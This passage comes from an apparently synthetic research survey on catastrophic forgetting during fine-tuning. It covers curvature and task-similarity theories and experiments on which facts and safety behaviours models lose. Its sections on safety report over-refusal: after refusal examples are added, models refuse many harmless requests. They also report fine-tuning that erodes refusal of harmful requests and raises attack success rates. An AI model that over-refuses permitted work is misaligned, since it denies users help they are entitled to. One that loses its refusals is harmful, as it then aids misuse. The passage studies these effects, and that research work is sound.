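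Since each skill has its own matrix, this theory can in principle predict which skill suffers most. Springer and colleagues tested only how much different datasets damage one skill, giving safe replies. They fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets and calculated dᵀFd for each result, where F is the Fisher matrix for safe replies. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the datasets that made the models more harmful from the benign ones, with one exception. With LoRA, it showed no clear relationship to harmfulness.

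The gradient term matters again once the weights have moved away from an old task's minimum. After the update (0.4, 0.05), the gradient of task 1's loss is (4, 0.005). If a third task then moves weight 1 back by 0.1, task 1's loss changes by −0.4 + 0.05 = −0.35, so the model recovers part of what it had lost. Pretraining brings the gradient of the average loss close to zero, but the gradients for individual data types may be large and cancel out. Fine-tuning can then raise the loss on some data types and lower it on others through the gradient term alone.

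*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measures the two terms separately in Pythia-70M, a small language model. It fine-tunes the model on mixtures of narrow data and pretraining data, then returns to pretraining data alone and tracks how much of the fine-tuned behaviour the model loses. The larger the share of narrow data, the more the curvature term contributed to that loss. The curvature was steep along the direction in which the pretraining data moved the weights, so the model could lose the behaviour even when the gradients of the two kinds of data did not conflict. This account concerns how easily a model loses what it has just learned, and does not predict which of several old tasks will suffer.

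### How architecture moves the loss between tasks

Architecture affects the curvature matrix because it determines how strongly each weight influences the outputs on a task's inputs. In a mixture of experts, for example, some experts may receive none of a task's tokens. Their weights have zero curvature for that task, and changing them does not hurt performance on it as long as the routing stays the same.

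The update also depends on the architecture, because gradient descent moves a weight further when the new task's loss is more sensitive to it. In the two-weight network, suppose the new task's output responds eight times as strongly to weight 1 as to weight 2. Training then moves the weights in the ratio 8 to 1, as in the update (0.4, 0.05), and task 1 is forgotten. If the architecture reverses these sensitivities, the same training regime produces the update (0.05, 0.4), and task 2 is forgotten instead. Both networks learn the new task equally well and have the same average forgetting.

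Curvature alone is not comparable across architectures, because it depends on how a network scales its weights. If an architecture doubled weight 1 before using it, the stored weight would have to move only half as far, 0.2 instead of 0.4. Task 1's curvature along that weight would be 40 instead of 10, and the damage would still be 0.80. An experimenter has to measure the loss itself to find out whether one architecture forgets a task more than another.

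Architecture affects forgetting somewhat even in very simple systems. Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, simulated electrical networks that learn by adjusting the conductance of each connection. The layout of the connections changed the balance between keeping an old task and learning a new one. Each run had only one old task, so the experiment did not test whether losses move from one old task to another.

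### Where the approximation fails

The formula is reliable only for small updates. Watts and colleagues tested it on models with 60 million parameters, pretrained on 12 to 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. The actual rise in pretraining loss closely matched ½ dᵀHd at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the formula increasingly overestimated the rise as the learning rate or the length of pretraining grew, so it gave only a rough upper limit on forgetting.

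Lowering the curvature nevertheless reduced forgetting. Watts and colleagues pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if they are changed slightly. Among models that had learned the code equally well, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 with this method and 0.5 with ordinary training. Curvature along the fine-tuning update was also lower with this method.

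In a one-billion-parameter model, applying the method late in pretraining reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on three of four datasets, but not on the fourth, which was about music. The analysis measured the curvature of the pretraining loss as a whole, so it addresses how much a model forgets but not which abilities it loses.

The formula can also underestimate the damage. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe the landscape around a language model's weights as a basin. Models inside it perform almost identically, and models outside it lose all their capabilities. Fine-tuning creates smaller basins within it for specific abilities such as mathematics, safety and coding. If the bottom of a basin is flat, a formula based on the curvature there predicts almost no damage, even from an update that crosses the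 edge.

The full curvature matrix is also impractical to use, because a model with a billion weights has one with a billion billion entries. Springer and colleagues therefore treated each block of weights separately and compressed it with a random projection. They suspect that noise from this compression may explain why their score failed to classify one of the datasets.

### What the similarity of two tasks predicts

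The curvature formula needs the update d, which is known only after training. Theories of task similarity are meant to predict the damage from the tasks themselves.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, study networks in the kernel regime, where the weights move so little that each output changes in proportion to the update. A weight update d changes the output on an input x by φ(x)·d, where φ(x) is a fixed vector of features. They define forgetting as the squared change in outputs on the old task's test examples, which is exactly ‖φ(X)d‖², where φ(X) has one row of features per example. This is again quadratic in d, with curvature matrix φ(X)ᵀφ(X) up to a constant.

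Their theorem relates this quantity to three things:

- how strongly the old task's outputs respond along each of its main feature directions
- how far those directions overlap with the new task's
- how much of the new task the model still has to learn

Each old task has its own value, so the theorem predicts which task changes most. Under the theorem, a later task can also cancel a change that an earlier one caused.

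Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned, but they base this on an upper bound, so actual forgetting may be lower. For example, a model that has learned one of two very similar tasks may have little left to learn about the other, even though the tasks overlap heavily. In their measurements, the kernel assumption failed on handwritten digits, where the features kept changing as training went on, but on small sets of CIFAR-100 images the features settled after the first task.

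Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, derive exact results for a simpler, linear model. They assume that the model has more weights than each task requires, that it is trained to convergence on every task, and that a single set of weights would solve all the tasks. They measure how similar two tasks are by the angles between the directions their inputs occupy. After training on the second task, the model has forgotten nothing of the first, whatever the labels, if and only if every angle is 0° or 90°.

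When two tasks each use one direction, training on task 2 can damage task 1 most if the angle θ between those directions is 45°. Once the model has learned task 1, the update it needs for task 2 has a length of at most sin θ, in units where the weights that solve both tasks have length 1. The component of that update along task 1's direction is cos θ times its length. The loss on task 1 can therefore reach sin²θ cos²θ, which is 0.25 at 45° but only 0.03 at 10° or 80°. It stays low at small angles because the model has little left to learn, and at large angles because what it learns hardly affects task 1.

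The ranking changes if training alternates between the two tasks. After n rounds, the largest possible loss on task 1 is (cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ sin²θ. After ten rounds, this is less than a millionth at 45° but still about 0.017 at 10°. Similar tasks therefore do little damage at first, but the damage takes longer to disappear. Evron and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Doan and colleagues to the earlier paper's loose upper bound.

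For longer sequences, Evron and colleagues use the average loss over all the tasks seen so far to predict how much the model forgets. One of their results also indicates where the losses fall. They construct a sequence in which neighbouring tasks are similar but most tasks differ sharply from the last one. As the sequence gets longer, the average loss approaches 1, the highest possible value for any task. The average can get that close to 1 only if the model has lost almost every old task, so this is an extreme case of spread forgetting.

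How task similarity affects forgetting depends on the number of weights in the model. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyses two linear regression tasks, the second a random rotation of the first. When the model has far more weights than it needs, tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting. When it has barely enough to fit the data, forgetting falls steadily as the tasks become more alike. The analysis includes only one old task, so it too addresses how much is forgotten, not why one old task is damaged more than another.

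Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, also find that forgetting is worst at intermediate task similarity, but they define similarity differently. In Evron's model, the tasks have different inputs but share one labelling rule. Lee and colleagues draw both tasks' inputs from the same random distribution and use a different small "teacher" network to label each task. A two-layer "student" network learns from one teacher and then the other, with a separate output layer for each, and never sees the same example twice.

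The student learns new features as it trains, unlike a network in the kernel regime. Lee and colleagues can vary how similar the teachers' features are separately from how similarly the teachers combine them, and these two kinds of similarity affect forgetting differently. A single measure of "task similarity" therefore omits a relevant distinction. The model has one old task and predicts how much of it the student forgets.

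*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) comes closer to predicting which old task an update will damage. In its theory, a network's features freeze after the first task and only the final layer keeps learning. The overlap between an old example's features and those of the new examples then limits how much the old example's output can change. If there is no overlap, the output stays the same. A new task identical to the old one also does no damage, because it only adds training on the same data.

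Two results from their experiments with CIFAR-10 photographs seem to conflict. When a network first learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, a second task with objects caused less forgetting than one with animals. But when the first task had two animal classes and two object classes, a second task with objects reduced accuracy on the old object classes more than on the animal classes.

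Ramasesh and colleagues explain this by what the network learned from the first task. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so training it on animals interferes with what it learned about objects. If the first task instead required separating animals from objects, the network represents them differently enough to protect the animal classes when it later trains on objects. To test this, they added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce forgetting. The relevant similarity is therefore between the network's representations of the tasks, which may differ between two architectures even when they train on the same data.

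Similarity is also hard to measure usefully. In Ibrahim's resistor networks, the overlap between the two tasks' gradients at the start of the second task correlated with forgetting at −0.69. A direct measure of whether the tasks required opposite outputs correlated more strongly, at −0.94. In large language models, similarity between texts or gradients barely predicts which individual examples a model forgets.

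Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, remove similarity between tasks to study other causes of forgetting. They analyse a network with one hidden layer that learns a series of classification tasks by gradient descent. Each task consists of noisy clusters of points, and the clusters of different tasks lie in perpendicular directions. The network is very wide and training stops early, which keeps the network in the kernel regime.

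Because the tasks are unrelated, much of the interference comes from noise in the samples. A model therefore forgets an early task less when the later tasks have more training examples, which average out the noise. Taheri and colleagues found the same effect with real images. A network learned to distinguish 0s from 1s using 50 examples, and then 2s from 3s. The loss on the first task generally rose less when the second task had more examples. Wider networks also forgot less, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 hidden units made almost no further difference.

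The theory gives an upper bound on forgetting for each task. All the tasks in it have the same structure, so the bound depends on how many tasks follow and not on the task's content. The bound can therefore be higher for earlier tasks, but the theory doesn't explain why one kind of material would be more easily forgotten than another.

### The shift in outputs as a predictor

Another approach uses the change in a model's outputs rather than its weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) links the amount of forgetting to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the base model and the fine-tuned model on the new task. This divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer.

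This gives a single number for each fine-tuned model, so it cannot predict which old task the update will damage. In the two-weight example, the two architectures have the same output shift on the new task, yet one loses task 1 and the other loses task 2.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, start from a related idea, the mismatch between the model and the new data. They prove that the rise in old-task loss at one training step is at most

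C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of new data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. At a small learning rate the first part dominates, so a batch with four times the loss allows twice as much forgetting. They therefore lowered the learning rate on high-loss batches, which reduced forgetting by 93% on average compared with standard fine-tuning.

The proof considers the largest change on any possible example, which gives the same limit for every old task. Their experiments show how much this leaves open. They taught two language models facts about 200 fictional authors and recorded the change in four general benchmarks, in percentage points. With standard fine-tuning, the results were:

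| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new facts | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | −7.3 | −10.4 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | −9.4 | −21.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −19.6 | −3.6 |
| Average change | −9.6 | −9.0 |
| Worst benchmark's share of the loss | 51% | 60% |

The models learned the new facts equally well and lost almost the same amount on average, but Qwen mainly lost general knowledge, while Llama mainly lost the ability to follow instructions. The comparison cannot identify the cause because the models differ in size and pretraining as well as architectural details.

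An evaluator has to measure the shift in outputs on each ability's own inputs to predict which ability suffers. Springer and colleagues prove that if the base model is optimal at an ability, the loss on that ability equals the average KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' answers to that ability's prompts. Measuring this divergence requires prompts for every ability, but no correct answers. It also requires the fine-tuned model, so an evaluator can use it to detect damage before running a full benchmark, but not to forecast damage before training.

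## Experiments on which text data and behaviours are forgotten

Experimenters test how much forgetting depends on the data by using the same model and changing what it learns first or next. Most of this work on language models concerns facts or safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

### Safety tasks and capability tasks in both orders

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on pairs of tasks, one for capability and one for safety, in both orders. The capability tasks were ARC (school science questions), CommonsenseQA, and CommonsenseQA 2.0, which has only yes/no answers. The safety tasks were:

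- ToxiGenQA, which asks whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic
- BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for social bias
- SaFeRDialogues, which trains a model to reply gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark

Each stage lasted 100 training steps, and each result is an average of three runs. The table gives the points lost on the first task after training on the second.

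| Pair of tasks | Capability task first | Safety task first |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC, BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC, SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, ToxiGenQA | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |
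| Average | 3.8 | 17.9 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs. But BBQ accounts for 64% of the total safety loss and SaFeRDialogues for only 5%, so "safety" is too broad a label to predict how much a model will forget.

Some of the gap reflects how far each score could fall. CommonsenseQA 2.0 dropped from 61% to 52%, and ToxiGenQA, trained before it, dropped from 91% to 53%. Guessing scores about 50% on either test, so the model lost most of what it had learned on both tasks, even though ToxiGenQA fell about four times as many points. This does not explain why ARC, a four-option test that started at about 77%, lost almost nothing.

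The answer format may explain more. ToxiGenQA has two possible answers, and its largest loss came after the yes/no task. BBQ's largest losses came after ARC and CommonsenseQA, the two tasks that share its lettered answers. Half of the questions in BBQ's training set were deliberately ambiguous, and the correct choice for these is an option such as "can't answer". In ARC and CommonsenseQA, the correct choice is always a definite answer. A model that learned to always pick a definite answer would fail BBQ's ambiguous questions, and its score would drop to around 50%. The actual scores were 55% after ARC and 51% after CommonsenseQA. Ung and colleagues found that the model was much worse at the ambiguous questions, but confirming this explanation would require separate scores for each pair of tasks.

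Ung and colleagues examined whether the curvature of the loss could explain the forgetting. After training on each first task, they used 50 examples to estimate sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. The minima for BBQ and ToxiGenQA were markedly sharper than those for the three capability tasks, while SaFeRDialogues had lower curvature. Sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting between tasks. This correlation is strong, but it is based on six tasks, and two sharp ones could account for most of it. The measure also doesn't take into account the direction of the update.

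In a third training stage, retraining on 5% of the original safety examples (about 110 for BBQ) nearly restored the safety score, with little loss on the capability task. Five training steps on the full safety data had a similar effect, which suggests that the model may have retained the behaviour but lost access to it.

"Biased forgetting" refers to uneven losses, including those between demographic groups within one safety task. Ung and colleagues measure the gap between groups by subtracting the average loss from the worst-affected group's loss. The largest gap was 10 points, on ToxiGenQA after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, and statements about Muslims had the largest loss after each of the three capability tasks. On BBQ the gaps were only 2 to 5 points. The loss after CommonsenseQA, for instance, was concentrated on BBQ but spread fairly evenly across its groups, with the worst-affected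 group losing 49 points against an average of 47.

### How far later work supports the finding

Ung and colleagues studied one model and sequences of only two tasks. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used LoRA to train instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks, in all six possible orders. The tasks were completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. The researchers measured safety by giving the models 240 harmful requests and recording the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

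The attack success rate rose in all twelve sequences, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The three harmless tasks interfered with one another far less. Average forgetting on the two earlier tasks was at most 2.3 points, although a point of summary quality is not equivalent to a point of attack success.

| Last task in the sequence | Mistral-7B, attack success | Llama-3-8B, attack success |
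|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Python code | 62.5% | 22.1% |
| German summaries | 68.2% | 30.9% |
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |

Each figure below the first row averages two sequences. Science questions did the most harm when they came last but raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when they came first, so their effect depended on what the model had learned before them. In one Mistral sequence, the final stage, on code, lowered the rate from 72.9% to 57.9%. The damage does not require different tasks, since three successive batches of code alone raised the rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

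Much of what Llama lost seems to have been a general readiness to refuse. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 72.4% before fine-tuning and only 12.3% afterwards. An evaluator who tested only those requests would conclude that fine-tuning had improved the model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried mixing 500 examples of correct refusals and helpful answers into each stage. In three of the orders, this reduced Mistral's attack success rate to 1.0%, but the model then refused 66.4% of the harmless requests, up from 13.0% before any fine-tuning.

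Gemma-2-9B reacted less strongly, going from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% in the same six sequences. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) provides stronger evidence against the general claim. It reports that fine-tuning on knowledge and reasoning data weakened refusal in some Llama models but improved one measure of safety in some Qwen models. In one case, the tuned model refused every harmful prompt but also refused 15.6% of safe prompts, up from 2.8%.

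Safety may also be one of a wider group of behaviours that models easily lose in further training. *CapTrack* (2026) tested models after training on legal and medical material and found losses well beyond stored knowledge, with the largest in robustness and default behaviours. Instruction fine-tuning caused the most severe losses in every group of capabilities. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, caused much smaller losses.

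### Separating known facts from new ones

Facts allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can check which ones a model knew beforehand. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, asked each question 20 times, each time preceded by different examples. They kept only the facts the model always got right and those it never did, and discarded the rest. They then formed three groups:

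- 8,000 known facts for training, which teach the question-and-answer format
- 8,000 unknown facts for training, which the model has to learn
- other known facts, held out of training, which show what the model forgets

All the facts, such as which country a place is in, came from Wikipedia. The main results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two larger models showed the same pattern.

In the first one or two passes through the training data (epochs), the model learned the format and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the unknown facts from the training data, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at about 96%. The model therefore forgot old facts because it was learning new ones, not because of fine-tuning alone.

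Training only the attention layers kept held-out accuracy at 93%, but the model could then answer just 1% of the new facts. Self-distillation worked better. It penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a copy saved after one epoch on known facts. The model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty and lost only about 2 points on the held-out ones. Penalties on changes to the weights were much less effective, leaving held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

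The pattern was weaker with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Training on 15,000 Alpaca examples left held-out accuracy 7.4 points below its peak. The drop was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

### Which known facts the model loses

A 15-point fall leaves most of the held-out facts intact. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tried to predict which facts the model would forget. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 400 pairs from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology. Each pair links a term to its code, such as "nucleus" to GO:0005634. After each of 20 epochs, they tested the model on these pairs and on another 400 held-out pairs.

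Before training, the model gave 43 of the 800 codes correctly, and it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once during the 20 epochs. Of the 43, 22 were in the training data and 21 were not. Codes in the training data were 90% less likely to degrade at any given epoch than those outside it (95% confidence interval 68% to 97%).

Neither popularity nor latent knowledge predicted the losses, but 43 facts are too few to rule out sizeable effects. Popularity meant how often a term or its code appears in biomedical papers and how many genes or proteins it annotates. For the frequency of the code, the estimate was a 67% lower risk of loss, with an interval from 90% lower to 16% higher. A fact counted as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 randomly sampled answers was correct. This was a weak test, because a model that already answers correctly will usually do so at least once in 50 samples. Few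 of the 43 facts can therefore have differed on this measure.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) tests how changing one fact affects others connected to it by up to five links, such as a shared person or place. Some correct answers became wrong even at five links, and updates to popular facts spread more errors. This need not contradict the previous result, because popularity could determine how much damage a changed fact does to connected facts without determining which facts a model is likely to forget when it learns something else.

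Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how the new data can determine whether losses are spread across the old data or concentrated in part of it. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall every fact, then fine-tuned it only on new people. In one version, the new people's attributes overlapped with those of both sets, and recall of A and B declined slowly together. In the other, the new people's attributes overlapped only with those of B. Recall of B was mostly unaffected, while recall of A collapsed, partly recovered and later declined again.

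The model and the old facts were the same both times, so only the new data can explain the difference. Palit and colleagues traced the mechanism in a small two-layer network. The internal representations of different people share a common component, so each update moves all of them in the same direction. If the new answers lie in one region of the vocabulary, that movement makes every answer in the region more likely. The model then favours those answers over the correct ones for old facts whose answers lie elsewhere, although the information that distinguishes the old facts from one another is largely intact. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, the movements mostly cancel out and forgetting is only gradual.

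### Reversing the order of tasks

Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and Alpaca for five epochs each, in both orders. They converted both scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Order | Change on first task | Change on second task |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, then Alpaca | −24.5 | +13.4 |
| Alpaca, then GSM8K | −16.7 | +20.2 |

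Whichever task was trained first had a large loss, so the loss depends mainly on training order. Mathematics lost more when trained first, but it also gained more when trained second. Each task's loss was about 1.2 times that gain, so mathematics may have lost more only because it had more to lose. Wang and colleagues reduced the losses to 5.7 and 4.8 points by protecting the weights that had changed most on each task.

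A task's position in the training order also matters most in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), which trained Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in sequence. When the model learned to identify what a customer wants first, its accuracy on that task fell from 99.5% to 25.9% by the end. In the reverse order, it learned that task last and scored 98.9%. It now learned to write chatbot replies first, and its score on that task fell to 27.4, compared with 42.3 for a model trained on that task alone. Position explains why both scores fell, but not why the loss was 74% for identifying what customers want and only 35% for writing replies.

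Researchers have looked for task orders that reduce forgetting in longer sequences. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) found that reordering the same tasks could significantly increase or reduce forgetting, and noted that published benchmark results rarely specify the exact order. In *Sequencing to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Moussa, Hameed and Akhavain (2025) choose an order using scores that require no training, borrowed from methods for designing networks. Their orders reduced forgetting and gave a further benefit when combined with other protections. In *GRID* (2025), which trains short learned prompts instead of the whole model, training on hard tasks before easy ones caused less forgetting than the reverse.

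The best task order depends on the training method. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same four tasks in two orders. With randomly selected examples, the attack success rate was 7.8% in the first order and 15.5% in the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the first order was worse, at 15.5% against 12.8%. Khadangi found that forgetting varied strongly with order in ordinary models but much less in a model designed to resist it. *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (2022) replayed a small share of old examples and found that reversing a sequence of eight tasks made no real difference. The benefit of a good order may therefore be small when replay is used.

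### Three explanations of concentrated losses

A single behaviour or group of facts can account for most of a loss, possibly because models first lose what they learned recently and from little data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this elasticity. Further training changes a model's fit to a small dataset more than its fit to a large one, so the model tends to keep what it learned in pretraining and lose what it learned from the much smaller alignment dataset. This would explain why safety and default behaviours are fragile.

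*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) added safety data at different points in pretraining and later fine-tuned the models on mathematics. When answers were sampled in the ordinary way, models that started receiving this data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining stayed safest, and were safer than those that received it from the start. Safety training can therefore last longer when it is part of pretraining.

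But recency and small datasets cannot fully explain which tasks are forgotten. In the six-order experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the models learned refusal first and then the three harmless tasks, from only 5,000 examples each. Refusal declined sharply while the harmless tasks lost about 2 points, although the harmless tasks should have been the most fragile if recency and dataset size were decisive. Ung and colleagues also gave both tasks in a pair the same number of training steps, but they could not control for pretraining, which may have helped models more with science questions than with judgements about toxicity.

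Another explanation is that the test requires an exact answer. A small change in a model's behaviour can turn a right answer into a wrong one but hardly affect the rating of a whole reply. This fits the customer-support results, where models lost more of their ability to choose the correct label than to write a reply. It also fits the small losses on SaFeRDialogues, the only free-text task that Ung and colleagues used.

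Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, tested the effect of exact scoring directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on problems written under two conventions, both counted as correct, and changing only the order of the examples. Across twelve arrangements, the share of correct answers written in one convention ranged from 4% to 87%. A test that accepted only that convention would have shown severe forgetting in some arrangements. But the sum of the accuracies under the two conventions varied by at most 9.7% across arrangements, so the model could solve about as many problems each time. Stating the convention in the prompt removed the effect of order.

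The learning-rate schedule also affected the results. Across eight arrangements that alternated or mixed the conventions, the share varied by 4 percentage points when the learning rate decayed towards zero and by 22 when it stayed constant. Training on one convention and then the other, as in ordinary sequential fine-tuning, produced a strong preference under both schedules.

The remaining explanation is that the new data conflicts with what the model already knows, most plainly when new facts contradict old ones. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) taught GPT-2 models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more, and then 1,000 updates that contradicted the second group. The updates badly damaged recall of the contradicted facts and also of the first 2,000, which were unrelated to the contradictions.

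New facts can also conflict with old ones without contradicting them. A new fact about one town may disturb an old fact about another because the model represents the two towns similarly. Kaplan and colleagues isolated this effect in the experiment that best separates the three explanations. They taught the model which country each of a set of invented places belongs to. Some places had names made by combining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

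With a million new facts, accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points when the places had realistic names, but by no more than 4 points at any scale when they had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. The age of the old facts, how well they had been learned and the exactness of the test were also the same, so they can't explain the gap. The number of new facts and the form of the training were the same too, so a shortage of capacity or a habit of answering questions regardless of knowledge can't explain it either.

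Intermediate names gave intermediate losses. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting increased with the similarity between the model's representations of the new names and those of real cities, measured before fine-tuning:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
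| Realistic, with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each fact links a vector k for its subject to a vector u for its answer. One training step on a new fact with answer a changes the score of any answer y to an old question by

η [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_new · k_old]

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The first bracket does not depend on the old subject. The second is the overlap between the two subjects, and it determines which old facts the update disturbs. Over many new facts, the random part of these disturbances grows with the square root of their number multiplied by their average squared overlap. The model forgets an old fact when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, so facts with a wide margin between the two should survive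 longer.

This formula also helps reconcile the result with Palit and colleagues' finding that old facts survived best when their answers resembled the new ones. The update affects an old fact when its subject resembles that of a new fact, and the two facts' answers determine whether the update pushes the model towards a wrong answer about the old one.

All the new facts in the name experiment linked places to countries. The experiment shows that overlap alone can cause forgetting, but not that overlap explains the loss of refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several competing explanations for that loss, including similarity between the fine-tuning and alignment data, a tendency to revert towards pretrained behaviour, and alignment that affects only the first few words of a reply. Testing whether overlap causes the loss of refusal would require a comparable experiment,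 with fine-tuning sets that differ only in how similar the model's representations of them are to its representations of harmful requests.

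## Experiments on models that handle text, images and audio

Researchers can use models that handle images or sound as well as text to test whether training in one medium damages abilities in another. Unified multimodal models suit this test because they use one network both to answer questions about images (understanding) and to produce images from a text prompt (generation).

*Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four unified models. Each trained in sequence on seven understanding tasks: one was captioning photographs, and the other six were answering questions about finance, science, medicine, remote sensing, autonomous driving and text in images. Each model also learned 19 visual concepts in sequence. For each concept, the model was given 6 to 10 reference images of one specific subject and learned to draw it. All the training that changed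 the models' weights used LoRA.

The models differ in how much understanding and generation share, from most to least:

- Chameleon turns images into tokens and processes them together with text in one transformer, so both jobs use all its weights.
- OmniDiffusion shares its transformer just as fully, but generates an image by filling in masked tokens over several steps instead of predicting them one by one.
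- JanusPro has one encoder for images it interprets and another for images it generates, and a single transformer serves both.
- BAGEL lets text and image tokens attend to one another, but has separate expert weights for understanding and for generation.

| Model | Backward transfer on understanding tasks | Change in understanding after learning image concepts | Change in personalised images after understanding tasks | Score of first concept, before and after 18 more |
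|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | −10.4 | −3.6 | −16.5 | 0.46 → 0.06 |
| OmniDiffusion | −7.2 | −2.4 | −10.0 | 0.33 → 0.05 |
| JanusPro | −10.1 | about 0 | −4.5 | 0.58 → 0.06 |
| BAGEL | −4.7 | 0 | about 0 | 0.81 → 0.09 |

The first three columns of results are scores out of 100. The last two columns are Q-Align image scores, automatic ratings from 0 to 1 of how well an image matches its description.

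### Losses among the understanding tasks

Backward transfer on the understanding tasks did not track how much a model shares between understanding and generation. JanusPro forgot about as much as Chameleon, and OmniDiffusion forgot less than JanusPro although it shares more. This is not surprising, because separating understanding from generation does not separate the understanding tasks from one another. In BAGEL, for example, all seven tasks still train the same understanding weights.

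The training settings also differed between the models. Wang and colleagues chose each model's learning rate and LoRA settings by grid search, reasoning that the remaining differences would then reflect architecture and not poor tuning. But the search selected learning rates of 0.0001 for Chameleon and 0.0002 for JanusPro, compared with 0.00002 for both OmniDiffusion and BAGEL. Chameleon and JanusPro also forgot the most. BAGEL started with an average of 59.6% on the six question-answering tasks, compared with 25.6% for Chameleon, so it had less to learn and therefore less new learning to lose. The experiment cannot separate the effects of learning rate and starting scores from the effect of architecture.

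Chameleon lost most on medicine, remote sensing and autonomous driving, with drops of 11.5 to 18.3 points. If its backward transfer is an average over the six tasks before the last, these three account for 66% to 77% of the net loss. An even split would give them 50%, so the loss is moderately concentrated. However, an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper lists Chameleon's damaged tasks as captioning, reading text in images and autonomous driving, so only autonomous driving is on both lists. Reading text in images seems to have come last in the sequence, in which case no later understanding task could have damaged it.

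JanusPro's largest reported loss was 17.3 points, on the task that had improved by 45.8 points. The paper describes BAGEL's retention as near-perfect, but this overstates the result, since BAGEL lost an average of 4.7 points. For OmniDiffusion, the paper reports only averages.

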